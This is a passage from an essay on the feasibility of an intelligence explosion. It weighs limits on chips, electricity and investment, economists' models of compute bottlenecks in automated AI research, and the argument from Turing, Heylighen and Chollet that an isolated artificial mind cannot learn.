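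Carlsmith stresses that arithmetic is only one requirement. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, more than the memory of a thousand H100s. If a mind needs that much, the world's chips could hold far fewer different minds than their speed alone would allow, although many copies of one model could share the same memory.

### What happened to the 2015 forecast

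Dettmers also forecast when a supercomputer would reach his figure of 10^21 FLOP per second. He started from the fastest machine of the time, China's Tianhe-2, which reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP per second on a benchmark that resembles practical work. Getting from there to his figure would take 21 doublings. That would happen in 2037 if speed doubled every year, in 2053 if it grew at the average pace of the previous sixty years, and in 2078 if it grew at the pace of the networks that connect chips. He thought the last of these the most realistic.

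According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of training compute, the site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per second in 2026. This is peak speed at low precision, and Dettmers's benchmark is much stricter, so the comparison overstates the site's speed. But AI uses low precision, and even at a third of its peak speed the site would need only a year or two of growth to reach his lower bound.

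According to the same analysis, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and Abilene was to have 400,000 to 500,000, each about eight times as fast. That is a 160-fold increase in computing power in four years, and more than half of the doublings come from buying more chips. Dettmers's forecast failed mainly because he underestimated how much companies would spend. He had extrapolated the technology and assumed that nobody would pay for a machine that needed its own power station. Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, while the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses has a capacity of about 1,100 megawatts.

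### Chips, packaging and memory

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and a shortage at any of them limits the whole supply. A fabrication plant prints the processor onto a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then joins it to stacks of fast memory, which have to be very close to the processor or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) listed shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment among the constraints on data centres.

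So far these shortages have made chips expensive, but output has kept growing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and in the spring it had found that hourly rental prices were up about 30 per cent that year. Yet Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter across the industry has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before the next generation of chips.

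Construction time also limits computing power, but its effect is slower. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical for a site of that size. Larger sites take longer. Meta expects its Hyperion site of more than 1.5 gigawatts to take four or five years. As projects grow, companies have to commit money further in advance, before they know whether the previous increase in scale was worth it.

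Training runs have also been getting longer, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020. Runs of much more than a year look unlikely, because better chips and algorithms would make them outdated before they finished. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to build larger clusters, or link several, to keep training compute growing as fast as before.

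### Electricity and the grid

Before the current boom, Lahoz-Beltra (2014) argued in *The 'Crisis of Noosphere'* that a near singularity is impossible because the internet would consume all the world's electricity by about 2062. He assumed that information technology used 2 per cent of it, that stored data doubled every two years, and that the technology stayed the same. On those assumptions, going from 2 per cent to 100 takes fewer than six doublings, or about eleven years, so the crisis should have arrived by 2025 rather than 2062. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity, because each generation of equipment did more with the same energy.

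The IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. That share is equivalent to an average of about 44 gigawatts. If the ratio of power to chips at OpenAI's data centres is typical, all the AI chips in the world needed about 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so AI's power supply would roughly triple in five years. Chips also do about 40 per cent more work per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Together, the extra power and greater efficiency would increase compute about 17-fold by 2030, or 1.8-fold a year.

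That is still very fast, but at 2.5-fold a year the increase would be nearly a hundredfold. The IEA's projection therefore implies a marked slowdown, unless efficiency improves faster than it has. The main obstacle is local grid capacity. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and the IEA does not expect developers to build all of them.

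A few very large training runs could go ahead even so. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimate that the largest in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, a huge load for one grid but a small share of what the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined the limits set by power, chip production, data and the minimum time each training step takes, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder, a news site, reported that power and chips were the biggest obstacles. Such a run would use 400 times as much computing as Grok 4's, and a fifth of the computing a childhood takes, even at Dettmers's rate.

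### Money

Even if more computing is technically feasible, it may not be funded. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. In *AI data centers*, it also found that five of the largest cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter, to invest more than their operations brought in. After that, growth in investment depends on borrowing, outside investors or new revenue.

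The leading laboratories have been able to increase their compute faster than the industry because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20 per cent share becomes about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling their compute, investment would then have to more than double every year. Even doubling from a trillion dollars in 2027 would mean eight trillion in 2030, around 7 per cent of today's world output, and Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

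AI companies' revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from 9 billion to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter the company was spending nearly 10 billion a quarter on compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But no company can triple its revenue every quarter for long. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding will fail to sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029. Epoch AI agrees that the pace can't last unless the economy is transformed, but sees no reason to expect a "wall". Even with a constant budget, companies would add to their stock of chips for years, the chips would improve, and research would continue on existing machines.

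### Dettmers's argument from physical limits

In 2015 Dettmers argued that a singularity was far off, but in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) he argues that it will never happen. He no longer relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He now thinks that computers are too close to their physical limits to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do.

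Dettmers starts from the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the data still have to travel from memory, and the larger a memory is, the further away much of it must be. Engineers could easily make a chip with far more arithmetic units, but they could not supply them with data fast enough. Dettmers believes that graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, stopped improving in basic performance per dollar around 2018. Since then manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and lower precision. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers brought large gains, but going lower loses as much as it gains. He expects improvements in how chips are connected within a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

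The second half of the argument is economic. Each equal step in AI performance takes a multiple of the resources used for the last. While chips improved exponentially, developers could keep taking such steps at a roughly steady cost. If chips stop improving, the cost grows exponentially. Dettmers estimated that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. He thought a superintelligent machine couldn't avoid these rising costs, because it would find little left to improve in chips or neural network design.

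Dettmers is right about moving data, and few engineers would dispute it. His claim about stagnation is harder to judge. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, but that average includes the improvements he says can't be repeated. Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs AI agents is better evidence, because it takes memory and communication between chips into account. By this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for plain arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. So hardware makers were still making large gains at the bottleneck he describes, though we can't tell from one year's figures how long this will continue.

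Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied that developers use existing chips badly. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain in performance. He and Dettmers debated this in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast. If Fu is right, the end of scaling is further away than Dettmers thinks, but the tenfold gain would be another one-time improvement, equal to only about two and a half years of growth at the current rate.

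The ultimate physical limits are much further off. At the energy efficiency of OpenAI's data centres in 2025, 20 watts supports about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives a limit of 10^19 for current multiplier designs, about half a million times higher. Nobody knows how to build machines close to that limit, and the energy needed to move data may keep them far from it. But since thermodynamics leaves so much room for improvement, a claim that progress stops in 2027 has to be about silicon chip engineering.

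The amount of compute in the world could keep growing even if chip design stopped improving entirely. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that chips could still get cheaper to make, because manufacturers keep learning and factories keep getting larger. Manufacturers could also make more chips, but that would take money and electricity, so growth in compute would depend on how fast those can grow.

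### Stopped, slowed or only made expensive?

None of these limits stops growth within the next few years, but they affect its speed. The dates below show how much the speed changes when the largest training run would reach 10^30 FLOP, the amount of computing a brain does during childhood at the rate Dettmers estimates. They start from Grok 4 in mid-2025 and assume steady growth.

| Growth in the largest run each year | What would produce it | Year it reaches 10^30 FLOP |
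|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The trend since 2020 continues | 2030 |
| 2.5-fold | Runs grow as fast as new chip capacity has since 2024 | 2033 |
| 1.8-fold | Runs grow with the power supply that the IEA projects | 2038 |
| 1.3-fold | Budgets stay flat and only chips improve | 2054 |

The first row is the least likely, because it requires spending that Epoch AI considers impossible without an economic transformation. The last is close to what a sceptic about AI investment should expect, provided that chips keep improving. If Dettmers is right that they won't, a flat budget would not buy enough computing. So on the highest estimate of what a mind needs, the wait could be a few years or several decades, depending on how much computing can be built. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the wait doesn't depend on this, because training runs passed 10^24 FLOP years ago.

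Limits on computing power matter mostly because much of AI's recent progress has come with a growth in compute that can't continue for long at the present rate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) argues that current trends can continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown. If AI hasn't begun to pay for its own expansion by about then, each further increase in compute will take longer, and progress will depend more on better algorithms.

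## Whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Better algorithms could keep AI improving after the growth in compute slows, but researchers need compute to find those algorithms. Suppose 1,000 people share 100,000 chips for their experiments, or 100 chips each. If a million AI researchers replace them and the stock of chips stays the same, each has a tenth of a chip. They can do far more reading, thinking and coding than the people did, but they can't run a thousand times as many experiments of the same size. Compute for training models or running the AI researchers could also run short, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, but most of the dispute is about experiments.

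People who believe in a compute bottleneck accept that careful planning gets more out of each chip, but only up to a point. Beyond that, ideas get harder to find and each advance takes more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down. The simplest growth model leaves this effect out because its only input is researchers. Some newer models also leave it out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, analyses how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves the other roles of compute to later work.

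### The ceiling on research effort

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. Let *K* be the compute available for experiments and *L* the research labour, whether human or artificial. Research effort is then

*E* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to compute. The number ρ sets how easily labour can replace compute, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, meaning ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits the result.

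The limit follows from the formula because, when ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term is left, so *E* can't rise above α^(1/ρ) · *K*. If α = 0.5 and *K* and *L* both start at 1, *E* also starts at 1. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−1), or twice the starting effort, at ρ = −1, and 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the starting effort, at ρ = −0.2.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
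|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, these figures are also the speed-ups that extra researchers would bring at first. The ceiling rises from about 6 to about 1,000 as σ goes from 0.71 to 0.91, and economists often can't measure an elasticity precisely enough to tell those two values apart, even in industries with decades of data. The ceiling also depends on the weight α. At ρ = −0.2, it is about 400 if α is 0.3 and only 6 if α is 0.7.

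The condition for an explosion is still *r* × *s* > 1, where *s* is how strongly research effort responds to more efficient software. More efficient software adds researchers but not chips, so with α = 0.5, *s* starts at only 0.5 and *r* has to be above 2. If ρ is zero, *s* stays at 0.5. Eth and Davidson assumed this and accounted for the lower *s* by halving their estimate of *r* instead of doubling the threshold.

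If ρ is negative, *s* falls as the number of researchers grows, and any acceleration is temporary. When *r* is 3, for example, and ρ is −0.2, progress speeds up until the number of researchers has grown 32-fold and then slows down. With the same *r* and ρ = −0.4, it starts to slow after less than a sixfold increase.

Epoch AI used roughly the second of these values to argue that a software explosion would soon end. It took the figure from a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economists' estimates of ρ, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. If AI research resembles the rest of the economy, the sceptics are probably right to doubt an explosion on fixed chips. But evidence from factories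 that hire more workers without buying machines may not apply well to a laboratory that can redesign its experiments.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company does its research as cheaply as it can. If so, a company should use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the increase should be larger the more easily compute can replace people.

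In their first version, the inputs are labour and raw compute. They found that σ was 2.58, so a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in compute per employee. At that value there is no ceiling, and an explosion on fixed chips requires only that *r* exceed 1.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

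The two results differ because the price of compute fell steeply while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they wanted raw compute, they were switching to the input that had become cheaper, as they would if compute could replace staff. But if they needed experiments near the size of their best models, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages as those models grew. Companies that spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it.

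Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it a lot. They reran the analysis in several ways, such as changing the years covered, and got the same split each time.

The data can't settle the matter because Whitfill and Wu had no record of what each company spent on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. The assumption also puts almost the same series on both sides of the equation, so the second version's close fit is partly automatic.

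The study is right that the dispute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, similarly concludes that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and that nobody knows whether they do.

### Getting more from each experiment

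Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, closer to zero than most economic estimates, partly because those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms need time to reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

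He adds that in the extreme case, enough AI researchers could simulate an experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labour could in principle replace compute entirely. This is a poor example because AI researchers also run on chips, and doing the arithmetic in their heads would take far more computation than running the experiment.

His better arguments are about the experiments. Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate the results to large models. They can also choose experiments more carefully, stop the unpromising ones early, and write more efficient code so that the same chips run more experiments. The last point matters most for the formula, because if a gain in software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is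 then *r* > 1 again, with no ceiling from the shortage of chips.

The sceptic can reply that this holds only for experiments on models of a fixed ability. A better algorithm reduces the computing power a small experiment needs, but a company will also use the algorithm to make its best model more capable. If the experiments that matter are those near the size of the best model, the two effects cancel out, as Whitfill and Wu note.

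Davidson answers that such experiments can't be essential. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments of a given size relative to those runs, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because the laboratories' absolute compute and staff were growing quickly throughout that period, which may have kept research from slowing.

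Some useful inventions needed very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued the innovations used to pre-train two prominent open models. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, took a negligible amount of compute to develop. FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the main calculations in a language model, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Both make existing calculations run better on existing hardware. AI can easily check this kind of work, but the room for improvement is limited.

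DeepSeek-V3 is a less convincing case. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites it as an example of progress with limited hardware, because export controls restricted the Chinese company's access to the best chips. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 2,000 chips for two months, but that figure excludes DeepSeek's own experiments. DeepSeek could also draw on published ideas that others had tested with much more compute.

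Davidson also argues that the manufacturing figure, ρ = −0.4, implies too low a ceiling. On today's chips, even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could make algorithms improve only about six times as fast. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and has some doubts about one below 30. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was sixfold. If that is right, better judgement alone would reach the ceiling, without any additional researchers. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

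His other argument is that AI can improve by several routes, such as better experiments, better data or better software around a finished model, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. The formula treats research as a single process that stops when either input stops growing. This is a fair criticism of the formula, although a route that isn't limited by the shortage of chips might bring only modest gains.

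Davidson, one of the most prominent critics of the bottleneck argument, still reaches a cautious conclusion. He expects compute to matter little early in an explosion and perhaps a great deal later. In 2025 he gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

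### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Extrapolating from small experiments works only if an idea that helps a small model also helps a large one by a predictable amount. Many ideas help more at some sizes than at others. The usual measure of an algorithm's benefit is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. An algorithm is scale-dependent if that factor changes with the size of the training run.

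The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is the main example of an algorithm whose advantage grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews experiments comparing it with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17, and the experimenters extrapolated it to about 91-fold at the compute in use when the transformer appeared in 2017. Another example is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training data. It is no better than the previous rule at 10^20 FLOP, but its advantage is tenfold or more in the largest runs.

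MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises the study behind these figures, attributes 91 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2025 to scale-dependent innovations. The smaller improvements that worked equally well at every scale added up to less than tenfold. Relative to the LSTM, and with the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months, with most of the gain coming from the switch to the transformer. The study may understate how much the gains depend on scale, because it counts mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each input, as a twofold gain at any scale. Later studies found larger gains that grow with compute.

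Estimates of *r* depend on how fast software efficiency has grown. If half of the measured growth appeared only because training runs were getting larger, that half would not have appeared on fixed chips. Lengthening the doubling time from seven months to thirteen cuts *r* roughly in half.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then a better one in 2026 with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. On fixed chips, the company could have used only 10^25 FLOP again, which would have produced a smaller model. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the new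 ones are only 2.5 times as efficient. In this example, the correction lowers *r* by about a quarter.

The two corrections differ so much because they use different baselines. MIT FutureTech compares every model with the LSTM, so each increase in compute adds to the transformer's lead and looks like new algorithmic progress. Davidson compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's, and since both years' models are transformers, most of that lead cancels out. He guesses that AI companies measure progress his way, every few months, but they have not published enough for anyone to check.

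Whether *r* is reduced by a quarter or by half affects whether current estimates allow an explosion. The 2026 review cites work by Ho and Whitfill that puts *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Reducing those estimates by a quarter leaves 0.9 to 1.4, which still allows an explosion if experiments need less computing power as software improves. Halving them leaves 0.6 to 0.95, which is too low for an explosion.

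Scale-dependent algorithms are also harder to discover on a small budget. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this problem for automated researchers. A researcher who tested the Chinchilla rule only at 10^20 FLOP would have seen no reason to adopt it. The transformer is a more encouraging case, because its lead over the LSTM grew visibly between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, and even 10^17 FLOP is less than a billionth of a leading model's training run. A million AI researchers running tiny experiments could have spotted that trend, though it is easier to find a trend after learning which design won.

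Most of this evidence concerns pre-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably also scale-dependent, because it can only reinforce successful attempts, and a weak model rarely succeeds. But nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute as cleanly as they have for pre-training.

However, if more compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, the past is a poor guide to what researchers will find later. Forethought's notes suggest that an explosion starting when the largest runs use 10^32 FLOP might draw on many algorithms that are useless at 10^27. In that case, scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely on today's chips, but not after another decade of building data centres.

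### How much recent progress came from algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute to AI progress. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. It then estimates how much ability extra training compute brings when the algorithms stay the same, using three families of Meta's open Llama models. Each family contains models of different sizes built in the same way. The paper attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms.

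Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, algorithms alone would have brought about 0.3 units of that, slightly more than half. But the uncertainty is very large. Depending on the Llama family, the annual gain in efficiency could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold, and algorithms could contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units. If research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, *r* would be about 1.6 for a sixfold gain, with a full range of 0 to 3.6.

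Ho and colleagues also assumed that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, because they didn't have the data to test this. If most gains depend on scale, 0.3 units a year is too high an estimate for a world where compute has stopped growing.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, compared with about threefold in an earlier study of pre-training. But the larger figure describes developers who are catching up, who know that the goal is achievable and can often copy the methods or train on the outputs of whoever got there first. An intelligence explosion depends on how fast the leaders can find new methods.

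In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Part of his evidence is that most 2026 Claude models were trained with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable at the time. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), although a reply there points out that the very largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

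Kaplan also published figures for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. A lower loss usually means a better base model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored only 137. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the comparison in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

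Much of the progress in that period therefore came after pre-training, mostly from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, but the loss doesn't reflect that compute. Pre-training still mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2.

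Kaplan's account is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the compute bottleneck. A million H100 chips running at a third of their peak speed perform 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half days. A company that reserved a million H100s for research could run a hundred experiments a year, each using as much compute as training a typical 2026 Claude model. If leading models stay near that size, even full-scale experiments are feasible, and better software would reduce the compute they need. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a similar conclusion in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

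But the size of the final training run is weak evidence of how much compute went into finding the algorithms behind it. Anthropic made these advances while its total compute was growing several-fold a year, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The algorithms may have come quickly because the company could run more experiments every month. No leading laboratory has had to keep improving its algorithms for several years on the same chips.

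## The argument that an isolated artificial brain cannot learn

Even unlimited compute would not help a mind that had too little to learn from, and this is where the isolation argument starts.

### How Turing, Heylighen and Chollet put it

Alan Turing made the observation behind this argument in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that an isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power", and that people must spend some twenty years absorbing other people's techniques before they can make a few discoveries of their own. He therefore regarded the search for new techniques as the work of the human community as a whole.

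He concluded that machines would need an education. He thought the surest method would be to give a machine cameras, microphones and wheels and let it roam the countryside, but that this would be slow and impractical. He preferred to start with a "brain" that had almost no body and try it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these. Although it has turned out to be one of the things that machines without bodies do best, he doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement.

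Francis Heylighen argues against the singularity in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a response to Chalmers. He treats intelligence as an ability to adapt. The world is too complicated for anyone to work out the right action in advance, so a mind has to repeatedly act, observe the result and correct itself. People get rich feedback on what they do because their senses and muscles carry a great deal of information, while a program sealed inside a computer gets almost none.

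Heylighen then argues that a mind needs some sense of what is good or bad before it can tell a problem from a harmless fact, or a solution from a failure. People learn this by living. A sealed AI would therefore lack a direction in which to improve, as well as facts about the world. He argues that it could not make up for this by working on itself, because a process applied repeatedly to its own output tends to settle at a fixed point, where further repetition changes nothing.

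Yet Heylighen didn't think a singularity was distant, because he expected superhuman intelligence to emerge fairly soon from the "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. Chalmers counted him among the seven wholehearted sceptics in a collection of 26 commentaries, which is fair only if a singularity must come from machines alone.

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet reached the more negative conclusion that improving a brain cannot raise intelligence indefinitely, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce more. In the AI Podcast interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together, and that improving one part of such a system creates a bottleneck in another. He suggests that many people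 today may be as gifted as Einstein but remain like Einstein in the patent office because they never meet the right problem at the right time. Chollet thinks civilisation as a whole already improves itself, and that AI will help it continue at a roughly linear pace.

Put together, the argument runs:

1. A mind becomes intelligent through rich feedback from acting in the world and living among others.
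2. It learns which goals are worth pursuing in the same way.
3. An isolated artificial brain gets no such feedback.
4. It cannot replace that feedback by working on itself, because closed self-improvement soon reaches a fixed point.
5. So an isolated artificial brain cannot surpass humans.

The first two premises have to be true of every possible mind. If they describe only how humans happen to develop, the conclusion doesn't follow.

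### Closed loops and fixed points

Heylighen illustrates the fixed point with square roots. Taking the square root of 10,000 repeatedly gives 100, 10, and then about 3.2, 1.8 and 1.3, and the results keep approaching 1. Starting from 0.0001 also leads to 1. More repetitions only bring the result closer to 1.

His other example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster without changing what they do. If it rewrites its own code, it becomes faster but still does the same kind of rewriting, so it finds the same improvements, only sooner. After a few rounds, it has nothing left to change.

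Both examples are correct, but they don't show that a self-improving AI would settle down, because the outcome depends on which operation one repeats. Squaring also has a fixed point at 1, yet squaring 1.1 six times in a row gives about 446. Near a fixed point, each repetition multiplies a small deviation by roughly the function's slope there. At 1, the slope is one half for the square root, so deviations shrink, and 2 for squaring, so they grow. Heylighen would have to show that AI research resembles the square root. Researchers estimate *r* to find out whether it does.

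The supercompiler is also a special case, because its designers require it to leave the function of every program unchanged. It therefore can't give its successor any new ability, but an AI that finds a better learning algorithm can.

In the same collection, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected, as Walsh later did, that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require each generation to be more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount, which excludes such a series. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether real systems would keep achieving that minimum gain. Chalmers considers this the central question and regretted that none of the commentators concentrated on it. Heylighen's fixed points are relevant to this question, though he offered no measurements.

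Chalmers also repeats a parody that a teacher offered at a talk in Berkeley. If people could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train better teachers still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that this would fail because pupils' brains have limited capacity, and because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. The comparison isn't exact, since AI designers can change the learner as well as the lessons, but it shows that being good at a skill and able to pass it on need not start a runaway process.

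A better reason to expect a closed system to stall is that reasoning can't settle a question that the system's rules and data leave open. If all the recorded evidence is equally compatible with a drug working and with its failing, more thought will not reveal which is true. An isolated AI would therefore remain ignorant of many facts about the world, though it might still become extremely good at chess or mathematics, where the rules determine the answers. The premise that a closed system will stall is much more plausible for medicine than for mathematics.

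### What isolation does to animals and people

*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (Richard Held and Alan Hein, 1963) reports the best-known experiment on the need for a body. Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens and kept most of them in darkness until they were eight to twelve weeks old. For three hours a day, they put each pair in a lit carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so the two had much the same visual experience. Held and Hein then placed the kittens above a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. Every active kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials, while the passive kittens did so only about half the time.

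*Rediscovering Richard Held* describes the experiment as having become iconic in the literature on the links between action and perception. Its result is less dramatic than its reputation, because the passive kittens behaved normally after 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room.

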